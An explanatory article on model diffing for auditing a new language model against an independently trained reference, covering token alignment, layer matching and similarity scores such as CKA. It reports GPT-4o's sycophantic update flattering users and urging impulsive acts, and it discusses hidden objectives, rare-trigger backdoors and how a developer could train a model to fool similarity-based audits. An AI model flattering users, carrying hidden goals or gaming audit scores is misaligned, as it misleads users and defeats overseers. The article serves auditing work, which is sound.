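# Comparing Concepts Across Independently Trained Models to Audit a New Model

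## The audit question and how two models are lined up

Model diffing means comparing two AI models to find differences in their outputs or in the computation that produces those outputs. The name comes from software, where a programmer reviewing a new version of a program reads the "diff", the list of changed lines, and mostly skips the rest. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) describes the hope that people could review the safety of a new model in the same way, by concentrating on how it has changed from one already in use. The paper traces the idea to a team at OpenAI in 2018.

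Whoever writes a test of a model's behaviour has to decide beforehand what to test for. A set of questions about bomb-making, for example, won't show whether the model has started telling people to stop taking their medication. An auditor might get round this by comparing the new model with a reference, which is an older model they have good reason to trust, such as a long record of use without serious trouble. The auditor could use a list of the concepts that the new model has and the reference lacks to find things worth testing, including some that nobody had thought of.

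OpenAI ran into this weakness in April 2025. On the 24th and 25th, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The problem was clear by the 27th, and the next day OpenAI began restoring the old version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

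OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company tested the update before release. The prepared evaluations of behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk with each model before release thought that its behaviour felt slightly off. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because of the good test results, despite the testers' concerns.

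Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, say that model diffing could "hypothetically" have flagged the GPT-4o update before it reached the public. They did not run the comparison on GPT-4o, so the case shows why an auditor would want such a tool but is not evidence that the tool works. The update was further training of an existing model, which makes the two versions much simpler to compare than two unrelated models. The change itself may be harder to detect, because the older GPT-4o almost certainly had a concept of flattery already. A comparison would have had to show that this old concept was active in more contexts, and a list of new concepts might have left it out.

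A reference is also useful after an auditor has found something odd. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) describes a hypothetical new model that refuses requests unevenly across groups of people. The auditor wants to know whether most models do this or only this one. If it is only this one, the cause might be a hidden objective, which is an aim that shapes the model's behaviour but that the model does not disclose. The two cases need different remedies, and the auditor may not be able to tell them apart from behaviour alone. Looking inside the model requires access to its internal numbers, so an outside auditor needs either public weights or the developer's cooperation.

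### Activations, features and steering

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes them through a stack of layers, often a few dozen, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token. This list is called an activation, and its length is the model's width. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with a width of 2,880, with a small DeepSeek model that has a width of 4,096. Researchers usually take activations from the residual stream, a running total that every layer reads from and adds to. The activations of one layer over a whole body of text make up a representation.

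People can seldom interpret a single number from the list, but directions are easier to interpret. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) searched the activations of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and found a direction that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. The activation points strongly along this direction when the text mentions the bridge, and more weakly for similar bridges and other monuments. The direction also responds to pictures of the bridge. A direction of this kind is called a feature, and features serve as the working stand-in for concepts.

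Models appear to represent far more features than an activation has dimensions. Under the superposition hypothesis, the features share the space by pointing in nearly perpendicular directions. For example, a toy model of width 2 can have three features whose directions lie 120 degrees apart. When only the first is active, at strength 1, a reading along either of the others gives −0.5, and ignoring negative readings removes this interference. When all three are active at strength 1, the directions cancel and the activation is zero, so the features can't be recovered. Superposition therefore works only while few features are active at once. A space of thousands of dimensions has room for an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions, and any two of them interfere far less than in the toy model.

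A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that tries to undo this packing. Its first half computes a strength f for each feature in a long learned list, the dictionary, and sets negative results to zero. Its second half rebuilds the activation x as a sum,

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where each d is a feature's direction and b is a constant offset. Training rewards an accurate sum and penalises large strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. For the word "bridge" in a sentence about San Francisco, the result might be 4 parts Golden Gate Bridge, 1 part tourist attractions and a little of something else. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average fewer than 300 were active on a token, and the sums accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. That could leave as much as a third of the variance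 outside the dictionary, and a difference between two models that sits in the remainder will not appear in any list of features.

A feature that activates whenever a concept is present may still have no effect on how the model responds to it. Researchers can test this by steering, which means adding or subtracting the feature's direction while the model runs and watching the output. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reports that when the company's researchers turned up the bridge feature, the model talked about the Golden Gate Bridge. United Nations University's *Unveiling the Mind of Claude 3 Sonnet* describes an experiment closer to the GPT-4o affair, in which researchers held a feature for sycophantic praise at five times its normal level and the model produced exaggerated flattery.

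### Why neuron 5 has no partner

Independently trained models start from separate random weights, so comparing them neuron by neuron, such as neuron 5 in the new model with neuron 5 in the reference, does not work. Here, "neuron" means one position in the activation.

The order of the positions is arbitrary. If you swap positions 5 and 900 throughout a model's residual stream, and make the same swap in every weight matrix that reads from it or writes to it, the model's outputs stay exactly the same. So nothing in training makes position 5 represent the same thing in both models. The models may also differ in width, in which case position 3,000 might exist in only one of them. And because of superposition, each position carries a little of many features, in a mixture specific to that model, so even a perfect reordering would not match the positions one to one.

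*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) measured this mismatch in four models of roughly a billion parameters each, from four different families. It matched every position in one model with the position in another that correlated with it best across 300,000 places in the same texts. The median correlation was 0.14, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Pairing positions by number instead, such as 5 with 5, could only give a lower correlation.

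A fine-tuned model starts as a copy of its base model, with the same width, the same layers and usually the same tokenizer, and further training changes its weights comparatively little. Each position in its activations therefore still represents roughly what it did in the base model. Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model and found that almost all the features present in both pointed in nearly the same direction, although a few thousand out of a million did not. Because the axes are so well preserved, a researcher can subtract one model's activation from the other's and study the difference. Subtraction gives a meaningless result for two unrelated models, and it is impossible if their activation lists have different lengths.

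Auditors may compare a new model with an independently trained one, even though this is harder than comparing it with an earlier version, because developers often release models with a new architecture, for which no earlier version with the same layout exists. A base model can also be a poor reference. If a problem arose during the original training on a huge body of text, the base model and the fine-tuned model share it, so comparing them won't reveal it. An independently trained model might be free of the problem. However, two unrelated models differ in many harmless ways, and the auditor has to sort through all of those differences to find the ones that matter.

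### Lining up the two models

The auditor needs two tables of activations, one from the new model and one from the reference model. Matching rows hold the two models' activations for the same piece of text. The columns do not have to correspond. To build the tables, the auditor chooses texts, runs both models on them, pairs up the tokens, and picks a layer in each model.

**Texts.** Jiralerspong and Bricken drew 100 million paired tokens from an equal mix of web pages and logged chatbot conversations. They needed the conversations because much of what worries auditors, such as refusals or flattery, happens when a model answers someone. Ognev and colleagues used educational web pages in English and limit their claims to English. Wu and Che built their dictionary of features from web text, but to look for objectives they had planted in a model, they ran the comparison on that model's full answers,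 where the objective showed. A concept that never comes up in the texts has no row in either table, so the comparison can miss a behaviour with a rare trigger.

Running the models mostly takes computing time. Jiralerspong and Bricken needed about a day on three high-end graphics processors for each pair of models. Typical activation lengths can differ greatly between models, by three orders of magnitude across the four that Ognev and colleagues compared. Without a correction, the model with the largest activations would dominate any joint analysis. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore rescale both models so that the median length equals the square root of their average width, which is about 59 for widths of 4,096 and 2,880. They also leave out activations more than twice as long as the median. Their Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, produced some that were ten times the median,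 especially at the first token of a text.

**Tokens.** Each model has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and two tokenizers split the same text in different places. The third token of a sentence may be a whole word for one model and half a word for the other. Jiralerspong and Bricken solve this by widening a window of tokens in each model until both windows contain the same text. Suppose two tokenizers split the sentence "Crowds left unhappily in 1989" as follows.

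| Text | New model's tokens | Reference's tokens | Activations paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowds | Crowds | Crowds | Crowds with Crowds |
| left | left | left | left with left |
| unhappily | un + happily | unhapp + ily | happily with ily |
| in | in | in | in with in |
| 1989 | 1989 | 198 + 9 | 1989 with 9 |

The procedure works from left to right. Both models have the token "Crowds", so its two activations form a pair, and the same happens with "left". Next, the new model has "un" and the reference has "unhapp". Because these differ, the procedure extends the window with the shorter text, and the new model's window becomes "unhappily". The reference's window is now shorter, so the procedure extends it to "unhappily" as well. Once the texts match, the procedure keeps only the activation at the last token of each window. The next token, "in", matches directly. The new model then has "1989"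 and the reference has "198", which match after one extension of the reference's window. In total, the new model's six tokens and the reference's seven yield five pairs.

Keeping the last token makes sense because a language model processes text from left to right. At "198", the reference model has not yet reached the 9, so it cannot have represented the year. At "9", it has all the digits available, and Jiralerspong and Bricken hope that the activation there captures the meaning of the whole window. That activation will also partly reflect that the current token is a 9, which has no equivalent in the other model, so every uneven split introduces a small spurious difference.

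Uneven splits are not very common, at least in English. When Ognev and colleagues extended the method to four tokenizers at once, 93% of about 4 million windows closed on a single token in every model. Outright failures are rarer. Jiralerspong and Bricken tried 1,000 texts on each of two pairs of models and aligned 992 and 991 of them to the end. The failures were concentrated in chats, which made up seven of the eight in one pair and seven of the nine in the other. The usual causes were emoji, curly quotation marks and other special characters. In the four-model run, nine of 11,505 stretches of text failed, seven because of phrases in Khmer, Hebrew or Lao script and two because of 17-digit reference numbers. That corpus consisted of English pages with a few foreign phrases, so an auditor studying a model's behavior in Khmer should expect to lose much more text, and should count the losses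 before trusting the comparison.

Wu and Che instead pair tokens by the characters each covers in the original text. In the sentence above, "1989" covers characters 26 to 29, "198" covers 26 to 28, and "9" covers 29. Wu and Che keep the overlaps common to all their models.

Layer numbers, like neuron numbers, do not correspond across models, since one model may have twice as many layers as the other. The simplest rule is to match layers by relative depth and use the middle of each model. Templeton and colleagues chose the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet because they expected to find abstract features there. Early layers represent features close to the words of the input, and the last layers mainly predict the next token. Jiralerspong and Bricken also used middle layers, comparing layer 12 of GPT-OSS-20B with layer 16 of the DeepSeek model. Wu and Che chose a depth of 60% after pilot runs.

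The alternative is to search for the best-matching layer. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fix a layer in the smaller model and compare it with every layer of the larger one using SVCCA, a score for how closely two representations are linearly related. They then take the layer with the highest score. For layer 6 of the 12-layer GPT-2 Small, this picked layer 10 of the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium, while the halfway rule would have given layer 12. The two methods gave similar results here, for models of one family that learned from the same data. For models with less in common, searching is safer because it does not assume that computation is spread over the layers in the same way in both.

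Ognev and colleagues worked mainly at about 85% depth. In an earlier version of their experiment, features computed from one model reproduced on average 60% of the variance in another model's activations at that depth, and 65% at half depth. A preliminary result from Lindsey and colleagues suggests a drawback to comparing middle layers. They looked at which features three models of increasing size have in common. The early layers of all three grouped together, and so did the late ones, but the middle layers of the smallest model formed a separate group from those of the two larger models. If this holds generally, the middle layers are where an auditor is most likely to find new abstract concepts, but also where a difference in size alone will produce the most differences. Lindsey and colleagues suggest covering several layers of each model at once when nobody knows which layers correspond,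 though this takes more computation.

### Three families of tools and two kinds of error

Once the rows are matched, the auditor can use three families of tools. Similarity scores, of which CKA is the best known, reduce the two tables to a single number for how alike they are. Model stitching fits a simple map from one model's activations to the other's, then tests how well the second model runs on the mapped activations. Feature matching looks for features that the two models share, either by pairing up separate dictionaries or by training one dictionary on both models, and lists the features without a counterpart.

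Any of these methods can raise a false alarm, flagging a concept as new when the reference has it too, or miss a concept that is new. False alarms can occur because the tokens were badly paired or the layers did not correspond. Jiralerspong and Bricken prefer false alarms to misses because a later check such as steering can weed them out, whereas nobody goes back to examine a feature that never made the list. That is reasonable as long as the list is short enough for someone to work through. Even a perfect comparison will miss a fault that the new model shares with the reference. Wu and Che, who compare each new model with a panel of four references, point out that anything all four share will count as normal.

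## Similarity scores for whole representations

*Measuring the Measures* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of published similarity scores at over 100. The scores differ mainly in which differences between representations they ignore. Every score has to ignore at least the order of the positions in an activation, because that order is arbitrary.

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes the transformations that usually leave a similarity score unchanged. Some scores are unchanged by rotations, which preserve every distance between activations. Many are also unchanged by uniform scaling, which multiplies all the activations by the same number. The least strict scores are unchanged by any invertible linear map, which can stretch or squeeze the cloud of activations by different amounts in different directions, as long as it doesn't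 flatten any of them. Nearly all scores are unchanged by a constant offset, usually because the researcher first subtracts each column's mean.

To see how much the choice matters, suppose an auditor runs two models on four short reviews. Each model has only two positions, one that responds to the review's subject and one that responds to its tone.

| Input | Reference (X) | New model (Y) |
|---|---|---|
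| Film, praise | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Film, complaint | (1, −1) | (2, −1) |
| Restaurant, praise | (−1, 1) | (−2, 1) |
| Restaurant, complaint | (−1, −1) | (−2, −1) |

Both models have the same two features, but the new model represents the subject twice as strongly, so its activations form a rectangle while the reference model's form a square.

### Scores that compare relations between inputs

**Representational similarity analysis (RSA)** comes from neuroscience. The researcher measures the distance between one model's representations of every pair of inputs, does the same for the other model, and correlates the two lists of distances. Because this doesn't require matching individual neurons, RSA can compare brain regions, individuals, species, or a brain with a computer model, as the review *Representational geometry* explains.

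The four reviews make six pairs. In the reference, the four sides of the square have length 2 and the two diagonals have length 2.83. In the new model, two sides have length 2, two have length 4, and the diagonals have length 4.47. The rank correlation between the two sets of distances, which uses only their order, is 0.87. It is below 1 because the four sides are equal in the reference but not in the new model.

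**Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA)** uses dot products in place of distances. The dot product of two activations is positive if they point in similar directions and negative if they point in opposite ones. Let K be the table of dot products between all pairs of inputs in the reference and L the same table for the new model. Then

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where each sum runs over the whole table. The result lies between 0 and 1.

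For praise of a film, the row of K is (2, 0, 0, −2) and the row of L is (5, 3, −3, −5). The products of their matching entries add up to 10 + 0 + 0 + 10 = 20. The other three rows also give 20 each, so the numerator is 80. The squared entries of K add up to 32 and those of L to 272. CKA is therefore 80 / √(32 × 272), or about 0.86. Rotating the rectangle or doubling its size would not change this score, but stretching the rectangle further would lower the score.

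The same number comes from comparing columns instead of rows:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Apart from a constant factor, these matrices hold the variances and covariances of the positions, which makes it easier to see what a single feature contributes.

**Mutual k-nearest neighbours** keeps even less information. For each input, the researcher lists the k closest inputs in each model, takes the fraction the two lists share, and averages over all inputs. With k = 2, every review has the same two neighbours in both models, so the score is 1. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh and colleagues (2024) used this score with k = 10 on 1,000 images. They had tried CKA but thought it too strict for their purpose, because the exact similarity between a model's representations of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates,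 may not matter. The score depends on k and the number of inputs to choose neighbours from, as *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) shows, so two scores are comparable only if both settings match.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) orders these scores by how much they take into account. Neighbour scores depend only on which items are near each other, rank-based scores on the order of the distances, and CKA on the distances themselves up to a common scale. A distortion that keeps all distances in the same order can lower CKA while leaving every neighbour list unchanged. Two studies using different scores on the same pair of models can therefore reach opposite conclusions, even if neither made a mistake.

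### Scores that line up directions

**Canonical correlation analysis (CCA)** finds a direction in each model such that the inputs' readings along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs of directions, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until there are as many pairs as the narrower model has dimensions. The score is the average of the correlations ρ₁, ρ₂, … (some researchers average their squares). In the example, subject correlates perfectly with subject and tone with tone, so CCA is 1. The stretch has no effect because correlation does not depend on scale.

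The case for ignoring every invertible linear map is that the model's next layer could undo it, leaving the output the same. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, object that training does not treat all such maps alike and that how much activations vary along a direction carries information. They also prove that a score that ignores these maps generally can't distinguish between representations if the activations have at least as many dimensions as there are inputs. An auditor would need far more than 4,096 inputs to use CCA on a model of width 4,096. Millions of tokens would be enough, but a few thousand hand-written prompts would not.

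CCA also gives tiny, noisy directions as much weight as large ones. Two variants are meant to correct this. **SVCCA** (Raghu et al., 2017) first reduces each representation to its largest principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Researchers usually keep enough of them to account for 99% of the variance. **Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA)** keeps every direction but averages the correlations with more weight on directions that contribute more to the activations.

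**Orthogonal Procrustes distance** comes from rotating one cloud of activations until it lies as close as possible to the other, with no stretching allowed, and measuring the gap that remains:

d² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗

The last term is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how much it stretches space along its main axes. If the researcher first rescales both tables so that ‖X‖ = ‖Y‖ = 1, d² ranges from 0, a perfect fit, to 2. For the reviews, the singular values before rescaling are 8 and 4, so after rescaling d² = 2 − 2 × 12/√(8 × 20), or about 0.10.

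| Score | What it ignores | The four reviews |
|---|---|---|
| RSA (rank correlation) | Rotation, uniform scaling, anything else that keeps all distances in order | 0.87 |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, uniform scaling | 0.86 |
| Mutual k-nearest neighbours | Anything that keeps each input's neighbours | 1 |
| CCA | Any invertible linear map | 1 |
| SVCCA | Any invertible linear map that keeps the same components | 1 |
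| PWCCA | Uniform scaling (other maps can shift the weights) | 1 |
| Procrustes distance | Rotation, and uniform scaling after rescaling | 0.10 (0 is identical) |

Whether the stretch should count depends on the purpose of the comparison. If further training had only doubled the strength of an existing direction for flattery, an auditor would want to know, but CCA would still give a perfect score.

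### How CKA became the standard

Kornblith and colleagues introduced CKA to this field. To test it, they trained ten image classifiers with the same ten-layer design from different random starting weights. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the layer at the same depth. The match was correct 99.3% of the time with CKA, and between 1.4% and 15.1% of the time with the versions of CCA, SVCCA and PWCCA they tested.

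This result did a lot to make CKA popular, but the gap was much smaller for transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. Kornblith and colleagues found that all the scores did reasonably well on transformers, and one version of CCA was among the best. The test also covers only differences between layers. A score that correctly matches layer 7 in one model to layer 7 in another might still fail to detect a change within that layer that alters what the model does.

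Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, looked for this failure. They took the last layer of BERT, an early language model, and deleted its principal components one by one, starting with the smallest. At each step they trained a simple classifier on the remaining components and tested how well it told positive from negative film reviews. They counted a deletion as detected once the score showed a bigger difference than it did between two BERTs trained from different seeds.

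| Score | Components deleted before detection | Classifier accuracy by then (from 80%, chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA did not detect the damage until the classifier had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. This is because CKA weights each direction by the product of its variances in the two models, so a direction with a tenth of the variance in both gets about a hundredth of the weight. PWCCA did best on this test but failed the opposite one. It rated layer 7 in two BERTs trained from different seeds as less similar than layer 7 and any other layer within the same BERT.

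Ding and colleagues also checked whether the scores track differences in behaviour on unusual inputs. Among 100 models that other researchers had fine-tuned from a single BERT, accuracy on a set of trick sentences ranged from 0 to nearly 60%, and the rank correlation between the scores and the gaps in accuracy was about 0.5. They also tested 100 models built from ten separately trained BERTs, which is closer to an auditor's situation. The correlation there was at most 0.24 on questions involving antonyms and 0.12 on questions involving numbers. Accuracy varied less among these models, which may explain part of the drop.

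CKA can also fall sharply when nothing important has changed. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) copied an image classifier's activations for 10,000 pictures, then moved the copied activations for one class further and further from the rest, in a direction that kept the classes just as easy to separate. CKA between the two versions dropped towards zero, even though a single simple classifier could still sort both with over 90% accuracy. Moving just one picture's activations far enough had a similar effect. Language models produce such outliers without any manipulation, such as the oversized activations at the first token that Jiralerspong and Bricken leave out of their comparisons. These outliers lower CKA if only one model has them, but raise it if both models have them on the same tokens, however different the remaining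 activations are.

In another experiment, Davari and colleagues retrained a network so that a chart of CKA between its own layers looked like a Christmas tree, a goblin or a carrot. Accuracy fell from 85.9% to 85.3% at worst. They did not try to imitate a separate reference model, but a developer who knew which similarity score an auditor planned to use could probably train a model to get the desired result. Davari and colleagues advise particular caution when nobody knows how a model was made.

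### What newer benchmarks show

The largest comparison so far is *ReSi*, by Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), which evaluates 24 scores with six tests on language, image and graph models. No score is best in every setting. CKA, for example, ranks first for language models, eighth for image models and eleventh for graph models. *From Layers to Networks* (2026), which tests new scores on the same benchmark, also reports that performance depends heavily on the task.

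The *ReSi* test that most resembles an audit involves shortcuts. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues added an artificial marker to the training data that indicated the right answer reliably for some groups of models and unreliably for others. A good score should rate two models from the same group as more alike than two from different groups. On one image model, CKA separated the groups perfectly, with a result of 1.00. On BERT it reached only 0.38, and the best of the 24 scores, which were all based on neighbours, reached 0.64. Even the top-ranked scores for language models therefore often failed to distinguish a model that relied on a planted cue from one that did not. These models had the same kind of training on the same task, and two independently trained models would differ in many more ways.

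### A rare feature hardly moves the score

Even a score with none of these faults would work poorly for an audit, because it averages over all inputs. Suppose the reference has 1,000 uncorrelated dimensions, each with variance 1. The new model is an exact copy, except for one extra feature in its own direction. The feature has size 30 and fires on one input in 1,000, independently of everything else. A typical activation has a length of about √1,000, or 32, so when the feature fires, it is nearly as large as the rest of the activation.

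The variance of the feature is 30² × 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.9. With variances and covariances in the column formula, the 1,000 shared dimensions contribute 1 each to the numerator, and the extra feature contributes nothing because it has no counterpart. This gives

CKA = 1,000 / (√1,000 × √(1,000 + 0.9²)) = 1 / √(1 + 0.9²/1,000) ≈ 0.9996

The score is 0.9996 whether the new feature makes the model insert security holes into code or detects a rare punctuation mark, because the score depends on how much the feature varies, not on what it does.

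Assuming equal variances makes the feature easier to detect than it would be in practice. Real activations concentrate their variance in a few directions, which makes the denominator's sum of squares larger for the same total variance and brings CKA even closer to 1.

The other scores also barely change, if at all. CCA stays at exactly 1 because it stops after matching the reference's 1,000 dimensions. The squared Procrustes distance is about 0.0009 on a scale from 0 to 2. RSA falls to roughly 0.996 and mutual k-nearest neighbours to about 0.998, because only a tiny share of the distances and neighbour lists involve an input on which the feature fires. An auditor could not pick out changes this small, given that 97% of BERT's components had to be removed before CKA showed a larger difference than it does between two seeds.

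CKA depends heavily on how often the feature fires. It would be 0.99 if the same feature fired on one input in 200, and 0.14 if it fired on half of them. An auditor could expose the feature by choosing texts that activate it, but would need to know what to look for. A backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, is designed to be rare. Even if the score fell, the auditor could not tell from it which concept was responsible.

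### Choosing layers and spotting gross differences

Scores are more useful for deciding which layers to compare, because layers differ across the whole representation and not just in one rare feature. In *ReSi*, CKA's correlation with the distance between BERT's layers was 0.96, even though CKA did poorly with shortcuts on the same model. An auditor can repeat Chen and colleagues' layer search with CKA instead of SVCCA, then use a tool that works with individual features.

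Similarity scores also clearly detect large differences between models. Wu and colleagues compared 35 image models from six families, which differed in architecture or in whether their training used labels. For each type of score, they measured the gap between same-family and different-family pairs, in units of the typical spread. By convention, a gap above 2 counts as strong. The gap was 3.95 for RSA, 3.03 for Procrustes, and only 2.02 for a score that allows any linear map and so ignores more differences. This sensitivity is partly a problem for an auditor, because a new architecture alone will lower a new model's score.

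A strange pattern of scores can still point to a fault. When Kornblith and colleagues made an image network eight times deeper by repeating its layers, CKA showed that more than half of the layers were almost the same as the last one. Classifiers trained on each layer confirmed this, as their accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network. In a comparison of two models, the fault may also be in the auditor's data. If every pair of layers scores close to what shuffled rows would give (which is often well above zero), the tokens are most likely misaligned, and the auditor should check the pairing before looking for new concepts.

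## How far independently trained models agree

Comparing a new model with a reference is useful only if two sound models agree on most things, because harmless differences could otherwise hide a dangerous one. Much of the research on such agreement compares language models with image models, which have less in common than two language models do. This research has also produced the methods for telling real agreement from chance.

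### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on one way of representing the world, regardless of architecture, training objective or data type. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, images and text are the shadows, and a model that learns from enough of either should recover the same reality behind them.

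Huh and colleagues grouped 78 image models by how many benchmark tasks they could solve, then measured how far the models in each group agreed on a picture's nearest neighbours. The strongest models were much more alike than the weak ones. They also gave pictures from Wikipedia to image models and the captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its nearest neighbours among the captions matched the image models' among the pictures. The best score was only 0.16 out of 1, and they leave open whether the rest is noise or real disagreement.

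They offer several reasons for convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are better at finding the best one, and networks tend towards simple solutions. They also work out an idealised case, in which a model learns to tell things that occur together from random pairs. Apart from a constant, the dot product of its representations of a and b approaches

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

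which is the logarithm of how much more often a and b occur together than chance would predict. If rain and umbrellas occur together four times as often as chance predicts, the value is log 4, or about 1.4. If every event had exactly one picture and one description, these probabilities would be the same for pictures and text, and an image model and a language model would arrive at the same dot products.

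Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, so the condition fails in practice. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, add that the argument covers a particular training method whose relevance to language models is unclear. They also doubt that vectors with a few thousand dimensions can represent the dot products of billions of items.

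Even if the hypothesis is right, it covers only what models have in common. Shared tasks push models to converge, so there is no reason to expect them to agree on something that only one developer trained for. That would help an auditor, because comparing models would filter out the shared concepts and leave the unusual ones.

### Why unrelated representations can score high

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that a model's width and depth can raise a similarity score even when there is no similarity.

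**Width.** Suppose the two tables of activations contain unrelated random numbers with variance 1, in n rows and in dₓ and d_y columns. The true covariance between a column of one table and a column of the other is zero. The covariance computed from n rows misses zero slightly, with an average squared error of 1/(n − 1). Since there are dₓ × d_y pairs of columns, the squared covariances add up to an average of

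dₓ d_y / (n − 1)

This sum is the numerator in the column formula for CKA. With 1,000 columns in each table and 1,000 rows, a typical covariance is only about 0.03, but the squares of all one million covariances add up to about 1,000.

For the denominator, let both tables have width d. The squared variances of each table's own columns add up to about d, and the chance covariances among those columns add about d²/n. So

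CKA ≈ (d²/n) / (d + d²/n) = d / (n + d)

With d = 1,000, unrelated data have a CKA of 0.5 on 1,000 inputs, 0.09 on 10,000 and 0.01 on 100,000. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give a formula that also covers unequal widths. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared a pair of models with widths of 2,880 and 4,096. At those widths, unrelated data would have a CKA of 0.77 on 1,000 prompts and below 0.0001 on the 100 million tokens they used.

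These figures assume that activations vary equally in every direction, but real activations don't. Shi and colleagues give the exact average score after random re-pairing as √(Pₓ P_y) / (n − 1). P is a representation's effective dimension, which is the square of the sum of its variances along the principal components, divided by the sum of the squared variances. If a few directions dominate, P may be 50 in a model of width 4,096, and two such models would score 0.05 by chance on 1,000 inputs. The chance level therefore differs from layer to layer, and an auditor has to measure it.

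The chance score for mutual k-nearest neighbours doesn't depend on how wide the models are. With n inputs, each of an input's k neighbours in one model has a k/(n − 1) chance of being among its k neighbours in the other, so the chance score is also k/(n − 1). For k = 10 and 1,000 inputs, it is about 0.01.

**Depth.** Researchers who don't know which layers correspond often compare all of them and report the best score. Comparing a 24-layer model with a 32-layer one gives 768 pairs of layers. If the chance scores of these pairs were independent and followed a bell curve, the highest would be about three standard deviations above their average. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring layers resemble each other, but comparing deeper models still gives more chances of a high score. Deep models are usually wide as well, so the effects of depth and width add up. An auditor can still use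 a layer search to choose layers, as Chen and colleagues did, but the best score from that search tends to overstate how well the models agree.

### Correcting for chance

The score that unrelated representations would get by chance is the null baseline. Gröger and colleagues estimate it by shuffling:

1. Compute the score on the correctly paired rows.
2. Shuffle the rows of one table, so that each input in one model meets a random input in the other, and compute the score again. Do this 200 times.
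3. Sort all 201 scores and take the 191st as the threshold τ. Unrelated representations exceed it at most 5% of the time.
4. Rescale the original score s to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or to 0 if s is below τ.

A raw CKA of 0.60 looks respectable, but if τ is 0.51, the corrected score is only 0.18. A perfect score remains 1.

To correct for depth, the auditor has to repeat the whole search in every shuffled run. Each time, the auditor applies the same shuffle to every layer of one model, compares all 768 layer pairs, and keeps the best score. The auditor then sets the threshold using the best scores from 200 runs. Correcting each pair separately and then picking the highest doesn't work. When Gröger and colleagues tried this on random data, the result still rose with the number of layers.

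The test assumes that rows are interchangeable, but tokens from the same conversation aren't. Shuffling them individually would probably make the threshold too low, because a thousand tokens from ten conversations contain less independent evidence than a thousand tokens from separate conversations. Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffles that keep such groups together, so an auditor could move whole texts instead of single tokens.

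CKA also has its own correction for width, called debiased CKA. Each input's dot product with itself lies on the diagonal of the tables K and L, and it is large in both models whatever they have learned. Debiased CKA leaves these entries out and adjusts the centring, so its average for unrelated data is zero and it can be negative. Murphy and colleagues tested it by comparing a 1,024 × 1,024 table of random numbers to other random tables with up to 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose with the number of columns (from 0.07 at ten columns to 0.71 at 250,000, by their formula), while debiased CKA stayed near zero.

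They found the same problem in real data when they compared image networks with brain scans of people looking at the same pictures. Shuffling the scans hardly lowered ordinary CKA but reduced debiased CKA to zero. According to Shi and colleagues, the chance scores of debiased CKA have a standard deviation of about 0.0014 for 1,000 inputs, so even searching hundreds of layer pairs for the highest score raises that score only slightly by chance.

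### What remains after the correction

Gröger and colleagues then repeated the comparison of image and language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures and 204 pairs of models. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for mutual nearest neighbours it stayed near 0.85. A variant of CKA that considers only inputs close to each other showed no agreement after correction, so the models agreed on which inputs were near each other but not on how near. Gröger and colleagues call this narrower claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student.

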